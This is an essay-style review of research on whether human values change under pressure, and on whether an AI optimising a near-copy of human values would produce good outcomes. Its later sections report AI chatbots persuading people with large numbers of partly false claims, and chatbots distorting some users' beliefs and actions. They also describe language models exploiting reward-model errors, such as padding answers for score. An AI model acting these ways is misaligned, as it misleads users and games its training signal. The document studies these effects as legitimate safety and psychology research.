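People who underestimate how much they will change may give up too much to protect values they won't keep. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. The researchers could then compare, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered about the same decade of life. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. They were also willing to overpay for future chances to enjoy things they currently liked.

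The study's obvious weakness, which Jarrett (2013) criticised in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, is that it relied on what people remembered of their former selves when it needed data on actual change. A woman of 40 who likes to think she has matured may exaggerate how shallow she was at 30. If so, the 30-year-olds' forecasts could be accurate, and the gap between predicted and remembered change would come from the 40-year-olds' faulty memories.

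Harris and Busseri tested the idea on life satisfaction, using Americans who answered three surveys about nine years apart. They compared how satisfied people in the second survey expected to be in ten years with how satisfied the same people said they were in the third. Most were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that this result came from looking at average trends instead of individuals. An average can stay the same while people move in opposite directions, as with Ann and Carla. Harris and Busseri disputed their reply in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020).

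A person's satisfaction with her life is not one of her values. A fair test would ask people to predict how they will answer Schwartz's questionnaire in ten years, then give it to them when the ten years are up. Until somebody does that, the panel studies are the best guide. If the underlying twelve-year correlation is about 0.8, an adult who predicts that her priorities will be much the same in a decade is probably making a decent forecast, though a worse one at 22 than at 50.

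### Changing minds or changing generations

A society's values can change even if no individual's values do. Suppose the older half of a population rates tradition at 5 and the younger half rates it at 3, for an average of 4. When the older half has died and a new generation that also rates it at 3 has grown up, the average falls to 3.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, thought that people form their values while they are young and largely keep them. On his account, those who grow up amid prosperity put less weight on conservation and more on openness, and most change in a society's values happens as these people replace their grandparents. The survey has tracked many countries for decades and can compare people born at different times, but it interviews new people each time, so it can't show whether any one person's values change.

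Even following individuals doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that somebody's score depends on her age, the year she was born and the current year:

score = *a* × age + *b* × birth year + *c* × current year

The current year is always her birth year plus her age. So if we add 1 to *a* and to *b*, and subtract 1 from *c*, every predicted score stays the same. Researchers can't tell from any amount of data which version is right, so they have to bring in an outside assumption.

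Conclusions from the Dutch panel depend heavily on that assumption. Leijen and colleagues sorted people into four generations and concluded that differences between older and younger adults were mainly generational. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 people from the same panel, using narrower birth groups and adjusting for unemployment and economic growth. They found few generational differences and attributed most of the gap to age.

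*Human Values Across the Lifespan* reports that hedonism declines continuously with age across people aged 18 to 75. In the Dutch panel, older generations also cared less about hedonism, but individuals did not come to care less as they aged. Apparently the older Dutch respondents had never rated pleasure very highly, rather than losing interest in it as they got older.

Both teams also found some values changing within people after 25, mostly among younger adults. So cohort replacement can't fully explain changes in values, at least in the Netherlands, but how much it contributes remains open.

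### From stable answers to stable values

Schwartz built his first questionnaire partly from one by Milton Rokeach, who had asked people to rank 18 "terminal" and 18 "instrumental" values separately. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) suggests that deeply ingrained terminal values may be more stable than instrumental ones. But Rokeach's lists separate end states from ways of behaving, not what a person wants for its own sake from what he wants as a means. Honesty is therefore instrumental and a comfortable life terminal, even for someone who would be honest if it gained him nothing and who wants comfort only so that he can work.

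Schwartz's questionnaires don't record people's reasons either. A man could get the same high score on security for thirty years, at first because he is afraid for himself and later because he has a daughter.

The method of asking also affects how stable people's values look. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people to prioritise Schwartz's ten values twice within minutes. Some ranked all ten, while others saw five or six at a time and picked the most and least important. The second group answered more consistently. Nobody's values changed in those few minutes, so the difference must come from the task. Liang and colleagues think that people struggle to rank values they neither love nor hate. If so, some of the change in the long studies is probably values of middling importance changing order, and people's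 top and bottom values may be more stable than the averages suggest.

Most of the evidence that values are stable comes from peaceful, prosperous countries, where people can often choose surroundings that suit them. Someone who values tradition can marry within the church and live near her parents, and nothing in her daily life will push hard against that value. If she still gives the same answers at 50, that is good evidence that ordinary life didn't wear the value away, but weak evidence that it would survive a determined attempt to change it.

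Rank-order correlations are especially uninformative here because they can't detect a pressure that affects everyone equally. If a war made every person in a country care two points more about security, the ranking would not change and the correlation would still be 1. The shift would appear in the averages. The largest effect in Pop and David's analysis is the one for war, but it is based on three samples, so it is weak evidence.

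## What happens when values are put under deliberate pressure?

People's values rarely come under heavy pressure in ordinary life, and when they do, as in a war, nobody can see how the same people would have turned out in peacetime. Experimenters can apply pressure to some people and compare them with others they left alone. They have used essays, films, money, a conjuring trick and chatbots. Doctors have also accidentally changed what some patients want by giving them a drug.

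Pressure can change what someone does without changing what they value for its own sake. Suppose a man hears a talk about homelessness and gives £20 on the way out. He may care more about homeless people than he did that morning. Or he may have learned that the charity spends its money well, felt sad for an hour because of a photograph, or noticed his boss standing beside the collection box. The donation is the same in every case, so it doesn't show whether his values changed. If they did, he should still care more a month later, when he has forgotten the photograph and his boss is elsewhere, and the change should affect more than one kind of choice.

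### Persuading students to be kinder

Milton Rokeach tried to change students' values by making them dissatisfied with how they ranked them. He asked students to rank a list of values, then pointed out that students tended to put freedom well above equality, which suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students who disliked this description of themselves could move equality up the list. Rokeach found that many did, and that some of the change lasted more than a year. In 1979 he and his colleagues used the method in a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*, and reported that viewers later gave more money to related causes. But people chose whether to watch, so the viewers may have differed from non-viewers to begin with.

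*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes a later study in which the psychologist Gregory Maio and his colleagues asked participants to rank their values, then showed them an invented average ranking from their peers. The invented ranking put self-transcendence first for some participants, and self-enhancement, openness or conservation first for others. Participants then read a short essay in favour of the top-ranked values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Those values became more important to the participants, and the values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle became less important.

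*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) is the best-known recent attempt to change people's values. It reports three experiments with 142 undergraduates. For half an hour, students read evidence that people are kinder than most assume, ticked off helpful things they often do, and described a time when they had helped somebody. They also wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important. Other students did similar exercises about personality. According to Russo and colleagues' review, the exercises raised the importance of self-transcendence by 0.53 standard deviations and made students more likely to help. Four weeks later, the effect on values was still 0.43.

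A student who has just spent half an hour praising kindness may rate it highly on the questionnaire to avoid contradicting herself. The four-week result makes this explanation less convincing, since most people don't feel bound by an exercise they did last month. The helping also weakens it, because helping takes more effort than ticking a box. But the samples were small, and four weeks is short compared with the twelve years of the Dutch panel.

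How long a change lasts matters more than its size, because very light pressure can produce equally large effects. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, people with both Chinese and Western backgrounds looked at ten pictures from one culture or the other. Western pictures raised the importance of self-enhancement and openness by 0.40 standard deviations, and Chinese pictures raised self-transcendence and conservation by 0.43. These effects are as large as that of the kindness exercises after four weeks. The pictures probably brought some values to mind, and people rated those values higher while thinking about them, without any change in what they fundamentally cared about.

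Few experimenters have checked whether changes in values last. Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments designed to change people's values, as classified by Schwartz's scheme. Most used students, and only two measured the students' values again weeks or months later.

Most of the experiments also tried to make students care more about others, a change that students already approve of and would probably have chosen. We know much less about whether similar experiments could make them indifferent to cruelty.

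### Values that nobody has had to defend

Some evidence suggests that arguments can weaken a value. Kevin Blankenship and his colleagues, whose work Russo and colleagues also review, gave people a message attacking equality. Those who read it thought less well of equality and were less confident in their opinion of it.

Maio suggests this is possible because many values are truisms. People pick them up from those around them, who mostly agree, so they never have to work out how to defend them. Someone who has argued about tax policy for years can probably answer most objections to her view, but she may have no reply to the first serious argument she hears against equality.

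If Maio is right, some practice at defending a value should protect it. Other experimenters asked one group to write down reasons for equality and another to write down reasons against it, then had both read an essay that attacked it. Both groups later rated equality as more important than a comparison group did, by 0.57 standard deviations, so even rehearsing the objections helped.

A person can therefore care deeply about something and still be easy to argue out of it, at least briefly. Some people whose values have stayed the same for twenty years may never have faced a skilled attempt to change them.

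### Arguing for the opposite view

Some pressures work without the person noticing. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be free to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

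Participants filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a paper slip that covered their opposites. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed the opposite statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

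Participants failed to notice slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many then gave fluent reasons for the reversed position. Three independent raters, who did not know which statements had changed, judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. People noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed almost a third when they had originally chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Participants who described their moral convictions as strong in general noticed no more reversals than the others.

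This doesn't show that half of these people had no moral values. A participant who sees a mark in her own handwriting has good evidence about what she thinks, and no reason to suspect a magic trick. She may assume she misread the question and then look for reasons to support the answer in front of her. If she cares about both privacy and safety, she can argue for either side without caring any more or less about either value. But she has no settled rate for trading one against the other, just as the students who couldn't price their bets consistently had none.

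The general principles are harder to explain this way, but reversing them usually changed an exception or a priority. For example, one statement was that an action that might harm innocent people can still be permissible, and its opposite was that it can't, so nobody had to argue that harming innocent people is good. Reversing "I want my children to be safe" would presumably fool very few parents.

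Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the new opinions would have lasted if they had not explained the trick at the end, but because they did, we can't tell. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in similar experiments have come to prefer an option they originally rejected, after an experimenter swapped it for the one they chose. Researchers measured these preferences only seconds after the choice.

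### Paying people to do what they think is wrong

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a healthy laboratory mouse die. Some decided alone, while others bargained with another participant over a sum they could share only if the mouse died. Those who bargained were considerably more willing to let the mouse die for a small payment.

The experiment randomly assigned people to bargain or choose alone, so the two groups should have cared about mice equally at the start. A few minutes of bargaining probably did not remove that concern. In a market, people can share the blame and think about the price, and a seller can tell himself that somebody else would take the deal. He might still refuse the money the next morning if he were deciding alone, which would mean that his concern had persisted but influenced him less while he was bargaining.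 Law school administrators may have been in a similar position when they tried to raise their schools' rankings.

The effect of competition in general seems to be smaller. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (Huber et al., 2023) combined 45 experiments, designed by different research teams, on whether competition makes people behave worse. On average it did, but only slightly, and the result depended a lot on the experiment's design. This doesn't refute Falk and Szech, because competition and markets are not quite the same thing, but it suggests that the details of the mouse experiment account for much of its result.

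Neither project followed people long enough to find out what years of such choices do to them. Allport's idea that means turn into ends gives some reason for concern. An hour-long experiment can't show whether a trader who begins by ignoring his scruples at work will eventually lose them or still act on them at home thirty years later.

### A drug that changes what people want

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, which Berridge links to wanting. Doctors often treat the resulting movement problems with dopamine agonists, drugs that act like dopamine. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

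In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7% of 613 patients had an impulse control problem, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The disease could be partly responsible, and affected patients were more likely to have had impulsive personalities or similar problems before. But the risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist, which is hard to explain if the drug has no effect. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites a long-term study in which over half of patients on these drugs had a period of impaired impulse control within five years.

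The change often seems to be reversible. The review *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* concludes that lowering the dose usually helps. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of these behaviours were more common among people taking an agonist than among those who had stopped. Some of those who had stopped probably did so because they were gambling or overspending. If the behaviour usually outlasted the drug, it should have been more common among them, so the survey fits the idea that it fades after people stop.

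These patients provide the clearest evidence that a chemical can change people's motivation without giving them a new reason to want anything. It is less clear whether it changes their terminal values. Clinicians define the disorder as a failure to resist an impulse, and a person who is trying to resist must also want something else. For example, a retired teacher who starts betting online might hide the bank statements from his wife. His motivation has changed a great deal, but if he hides them because he still cares about their savings and what she thinks of him, at least some of his old values have persisted.

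Patients' own accounts could help to settle this, but few patients mention these problems unless a clinician asks about them in a structured interview. A patient may keep quiet out of shame, which would suggest that he still judges himself by his old standards. He may also not have connected the gambling with his tablets. The most troubling possibility is that he no longer thinks anything is wrong, in which case the drug has changed his judgement along with his desires.

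Doctors were slow to notice it too. The newer agonists had been in use for several years before researchers linked them to these disorders. Until then, a large change in what some patients wanted went mostly unnoticed, even though they saw doctors regularly.

### Losing an argument to a machine

AI systems can now out-persuade the most skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on political opinions and one on charitable giving. In the political experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The figures below show how much further they moved towards the proposal than people who chatted about something non-political.

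| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were.

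The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

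A conversation like this probably changes beliefs more than values. Suppose a woman opposes rent control because she thinks it will leave poorer families with nowhere to live. An AI gives her thirty claims to the contrary and she changes her mind. She still cares about poorer families as much, but her view of what would help them has changed. If some of the claims were false, she may now be serving her values worse. The experiments didn't measure people's values separately, so the idea that beliefs change more is an inference from how the persuasion worked.

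The experiment on giving measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, five to ten months after their conversations about the policies. Earlier follow-ups of persuasion by AI had stopped at two months. Among the 2,782 people who rated the proposals again, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the giving experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on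 what they did with it.

The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it is the best available evidence on how long such persuasion lasts, and it is fairly reassuring about the effects of a single conversation. The donation result in particular looks more like a mood, or an argument people later forgot, than a lasting change in how much they care about children abroad.

It is much less informative about someone who talks to an AI every day. If each conversation permanently moved a person by 1.9 points and the effects added up, twenty conversations would move them by 38. That is probably too pessimistic, because the twentieth conversation on the same policy would contain little new. But there is also no evidence for the opposite assumption, that the effects never accumulate.

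### Asking a chatbot who is right

Many people already turn to chatbots for judgements about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude itself to classify the conversations, although its ratings mostly agreed closely with human ratings.

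They looked for false beliefs about reality, judgements that don't reflect the user's own values, and actions that conflict with those values. For example, a user might wrongly believe her neighbours are spying on her, accept the chatbot's judgement that her boyfriend is "toxic", or send him a message she didn't mean.

About 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) contained signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% (roughly 270) contained signs that a user had acted against their values. Some users sent messages the chatbot had written for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". This regret is evidence that their values persisted, since they were judging the messages by those values.

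Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but they warn that this does not prove there were none. They could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. They would therefore miss anyone whose values had really changed, because that person would sincerely agree with the chatbot and have nothing to regret.

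The conditions for such a change were present. In several thousand conversations, users relied on the chatbot for moral judgements to a moderate or severe degree. They asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and they rarely disputed the answer. All three kinds of risky conversation also got a higher share of approving ratings than average, so training a chatbot on user approval could make it more likely to shape what users want.

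Even mild influence could matter if it acts on everyone in the same direction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how this might happen. Language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and the next models learn from those people. Suppose ten friends each have a faint hunch that a river is safe to swim in. Each of them asks a chatbot trained on their messages and gets the answer that it is safe. They take this as independent confirmation and write about the river with more confidence, so the next version of the chatbot gives a more confident answer too. The friends all become sure that the river is safe, even though none of them has tested the water.

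*The Lock-in Hypothesis* defines lock-in as a whole population becoming entrenched in a confident false belief. Its mathematical model produces lock-in when there is a feedback loop and people trust the AI too much. In its simulations, the diversity of both knowledge and values declines before lock-in. The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper claims only partial support from this evidence, which seems right, because people may discuss fewer concepts after they start using a chatbot for different tasks, and two people can use the same concepts while caring about very different things.

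### Nobody has pushed hard for long

According to Russo and colleagues, repeated and gradual pressure is more likely to produce lasting change than a single event. Gandhi would lose his pacifism this way in the thought experiment, one small pill at a time. Experimenters have rarely used this kind of pressure.

The closest case in their review involved four people who spent 180 days in a sealed habitat of 370 square metres, simulating a space mission, and answered Schwartz's portrait questionnaire about once a month. Power became less important to them over time. Benevolence, or concern for people they saw often, rose by about two standard deviations, while universalism, or concern for everyone, fell by almost as much. It makes sense that people who depend on three companions would care more about them and less about the rest of the world. But four people are too few to generalise from, and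 they last answered the questionnaire three days after leaving, so we don't know whether the changes persisted.

Each of the other studies has an important limitation. The kindness exercises and the conversations with AI had proper comparison groups but lasted half an hour or less. The Parkinson's drugs act strongly for years, but researchers have mostly counted behaviours such as gambling and haven't asked patients what they care about. Chatbots put pressure on millions of people every day, but Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time.

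Hardly anyone has tested the values that matter most to people. When students come to rate kindness slightly higher, or voters change their minds about a policy, we learn little about whether a mother would still love her son after five years of skilled, constant effort to make her stop. No ethics committee would approve that experiment, and no existing study comes close to it.

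## If a powerful optimiser pursued a close copy of our values, would the result be good?

Even if a mother's love for her son could survive anything anyone did to her, he could still suffer if a powerful system acted on a slightly wrong copy of it. The question of error tolerance is whether a system that had learned 99% of what she wants for him would give him 99% of a good life or hardly any of it.

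### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky gave the pessimistic answer in *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something whose goals come, reliably and in detail, from human morality. He thinks a good future could still look unfamiliar, such as a galaxy of strange beings trading goods that nobody alive today could imagine.

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that valuable things exist only because something that values them acts to produce them. Human values have many parts, which evolution assembled through a long series of accidents, so most possible minds wouldn't share them. Some parts are essential, meaning that a future without any one of them would be worthless even if it had all the rest. A mind that lacked an essential part would have no reason to add it, because nothing would be missing by its own standards. Yudkowsky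 makes this last point against people who expect any superintelligence to notice that its goals are wrong and correct them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some parts of human value are essential, which Yudkowsky supports with three cases. In the first, a mind has nearly all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. In the second, a mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. In the third, a machine has every human value except the value of experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure this last case is possible.

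He says only that several such omissions would be fatal, and accepts that others wouldn't be. Carlsmith quotes him going further elsewhere, saying that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. The three cases don't support this stronger claim very well, because each leaves out a whole component. They are weak evidence about a copy that has every component but gets each one slightly wrong.

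People also disagree about the cases. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of something wonderful, or with perfect experiences inside a simulation. Perhaps they would change their minds if they thought about it longer. If not, their ideal future is nearly worthless to Yudkowsky, even though they are human and he presumably agrees with them about most things.

### How close is close?

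Carlsmith's more precise version of value fragility applies to any two value systems that differ even slightly, human or not. So if people would hate the ideal future of an AI with slightly different values, the AI would rate people's ideal future just as badly.

He distinguishes this from the claim that people with slightly different psychologies would reach different values on reflection. Even if everyone reached the same values after enough thought, an AI with a slightly wrong version of them could still ruin the future. People might also reach different values but still be delighted with each other's ideal worlds.

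Whether two sets of values are only "slightly different" depends on how we measure the difference. A cake recipe that lists a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon differs from the original by a few letters, but the cake would be inedible. A French translation shares hardly any words with the original but produces the same cake. Similarly, two versions of human values could be close together in a neural network's internal representation but far apart by our standards. Value is certainly fragile under some simple measures of distance, but nobody knows which measure best describes the errors a real AI would make.

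Carlsmith also asks whether a close copy of our values would lead to bad results only under extreme optimisation. Even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips produces very little that people care about, but paperclips are a long way from human values. He suggests thinking instead of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. Most of the time it would probably act much as it should. Similarly, someone who wants the highest total happiness and someone who wants the highest average would both cure malaria, and would disagree only about whether to create billions of extra people whose lives are barely worth living.

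Similar values therefore seem to lead to substantially different outcomes only under strong optimisation. How strong it must be depends on the values and on the error, and Carlsmith doesn't specify an amount.

### Products and averages

The answer depends heavily on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a good future has twenty dimensions, such as freedom, friendship and discovery, and each can be anywhere from 0% to 100% of its ideal level. Overall value could be the average of the twenty or their product.

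| Future | Value if averaged | Value if multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Every dimension at 90% | 90% | 12% |
| One at 50%, the rest at 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| One at 0%, the rest at 100% | 95% | 0% |

The 12% is 0.9 to the twentieth power. In all three of his cases, Yudkowsky also assumes that values combine in something like a product, since losing one makes the total zero. This is plausible for consciousness, because it is hard to see what friendship or discovery would be worth if nobody experienced them. It is much less plausible for music, because a world without music would be poorer, but most people wouldn't call it worthless. Human values are probably a mixture, in which a few multiply the value of everything else and many only add to the total.

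Even when the true value is a product, some errors in the copy hardly matter. Suppose a system has one unit of resources to divide between friendship, *x*, and discovery, *y*, and the true value is *x* × *y*. The best split is half and half. A copy that gives discovery too much weight, and maximises *x* × *y*^1.1, would put 52% into discovery and still get 99.8% of the best possible value. Another copy might add the two and rate discovery just 1% more highly than friendship. By that measure, any resources do slightly more good in discovery, so the system would spend nothing on friendship and the true value would be zero. The second copy does much worse, despite the smaller error in its weights, because it adds friendship and discovery instead of multiplying them.

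In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that people could achieve. A rich, free and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of its potential value through one lasting mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or settling space badly. If a future's value is the product of several factors, a low score on any one of them makes the total low, and most futures will do badly on at least one. More futures come close to the best on views where value levels off once things are good enough, but they think these views have problems of their own.

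Even if the target is narrow, outcomes outside it can still have value. A future with 12% of the best achievable value would be a huge loss compared with the best, but it might still be far better than the present. Yudkowsky makes the considerably stronger claim that a near miss leaves almost nothing.

### Picking the top score

Goodhart's law has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that every option has a true value *V*, but the optimiser sees only a proxy score *U*, which is the true value plus an error *X*:

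U = V + X

Let *V* and *X* be independent, and let each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option has a score of *u*, how good is it likely to be? *V* and *X* have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to the score, and their contributions have to add up to *u*. Therefore:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

On average, half of a high proxy score is true value and the rest is luck. The best of a million options has a true value of about 4.9. Proxy scores are more spread out than true values by a factor of √2, so the top score is about 6.9, and the option that gets it has an expected true value of about 3.4. The optimiser therefore gets 71% of the best option's value on average. This percentage stays the same however many options it searches, so searching more options always increases the expected true value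 of the one it picks.

The result is very different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. Among a million options, the largest error will be around 1,000, while hardly any true value will be beyond 5. The top-scoring option almost always has a very large error, and its true value is close to that of an option picked at random.

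| Options searched | Best true value | Value of top scorer, normal errors | Value of top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 4.3 | 0.0001 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, searching ten options would on average turn up something better than searching a million. Online restaurant reviews may work like this. Someone who picks the best-reviewed of the ten restaurants on her street will probably eat well, but if she picks the best-reviewed restaurant in the country, she may get one that bought 40,000 reviews.

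*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If value and error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields only average value. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

Their main concern is a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they subtract a penalty for how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour. Training then aims for the highest value of

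E[U] − β × KL

where KL divergence measures how different the new behaviour is from the old, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. In the example above, about one in a million of the original model's answers has an error above 1,000. If training makes these answers as common as one in a hundred, the average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. Errors above a million originally occur in about one in a trillion answers. Making them as common as one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. So training can raise the average score without limit while keeping the divergence close to zero, and the answers are on average no more useful than before.

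Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens (the word fragments that models read) and some written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also used an algorithm to search for texts with unusually high scores, but the texts it found were too improbable and scored far too low to exploit in this way. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about future ones. A stronger optimiser might also find extreme scores that this search missed.

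Even when the errors have heavy tails, the result is only as bad as an average option. For a language model, that is whatever it would have said before the training, which is usually harmless. Carlsmith's argument for value fragility applies the same mathematics to every possible arrangement of matter and energy. An average arrangement is lifeless, so an average result would mean losing everything we value.

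### When value falls

In experiments with reward models, optimisation has improved quality at first and then pushed it below average. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Kwa and colleagues report that once a language model pursuing a flawed reward had moved too far from its original behaviour, its performance by the true standard began to fall.

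This would never happen with independent normal errors, so either the errors had heavy tails or they were connected to the things that made answers good. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are often connected in this way. For example, people may prefer a fuller answer to a short one, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The language model then makes its answers longer, which helps for a while, but it keeps lengthening them after that stops helping.

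*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the same thing can happen without noise. In its model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. She gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that proxy.

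One of their examples is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two in the proxy. Suppose the site starts out with high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can go below zero:

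| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because the site gains more in revenue and engagement than it loses in diversity and well-being. About halfway through, the designers would probably consider it a success. After that, each extra point of revenue is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to gain it, but the proxy continues to rise.

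Their main theorem is that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy can make the total as low as you like, given two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less the more of it there is, or takes more and more resources to increase. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy leaves out can get bad enough.

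The second condition fails in the table because well-being can't go below zero, so the site ends up only a little worse than it started. If the community could become deeply miserable, and its misery freed up more resources for advertising, the loss could be far larger. The danger of leaving something out therefore depends on how bad that thing can get, and pain can get very bad. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the proxy and that the robot is free to change the neglected attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from the robot if either assumption is false, although regular revision works only if the robot doesn't change things too quickly or wastefully.

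A copy can also go wrong by valuing something the original doesn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can be in an ordinary state worth 0, at an instrumental goal worth −1, or at a terminal goal worth a large amount, *M*. Each visit to the terminal goal leads to a very long spell in the ordinary state. If the copy values the instrumental goal at even *M*/20, the agent maximises its score under the copy by staying there forever, though each step is really worth −1.

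Suppose a man dislikes his job and works only to pay for rare, wonderful holidays. A system that valued a day at the office in itself, at a twentieth of a holiday, would keep him working until he died. Its copy of his values might look quite accurate, because it includes the holidays and ranks them far above work. If Allport is right that means gradually turn into ends, people sometimes make this mistake in their own lives.

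### How much would a safe copy have to contain?

These examples all involve particular errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to determine in general how much information about people's values a system would need. They consider an agent with a "consequentialist" objective, meaning one that scores only outcomes, and assume the agent understands its environment well enough to find the best plan for that objective.

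Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a random objective. The first will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but safe. The second might rearrange the whole world into something that scores highly on its objective but has no value to anyone. They call the value of the first outcome contemporary value, because it is roughly what people have before they deploy any AI. Primordial value is the best that people could expect from the second. They set a safety threshold somewhere between these two values and call anything below it a catastrophe.

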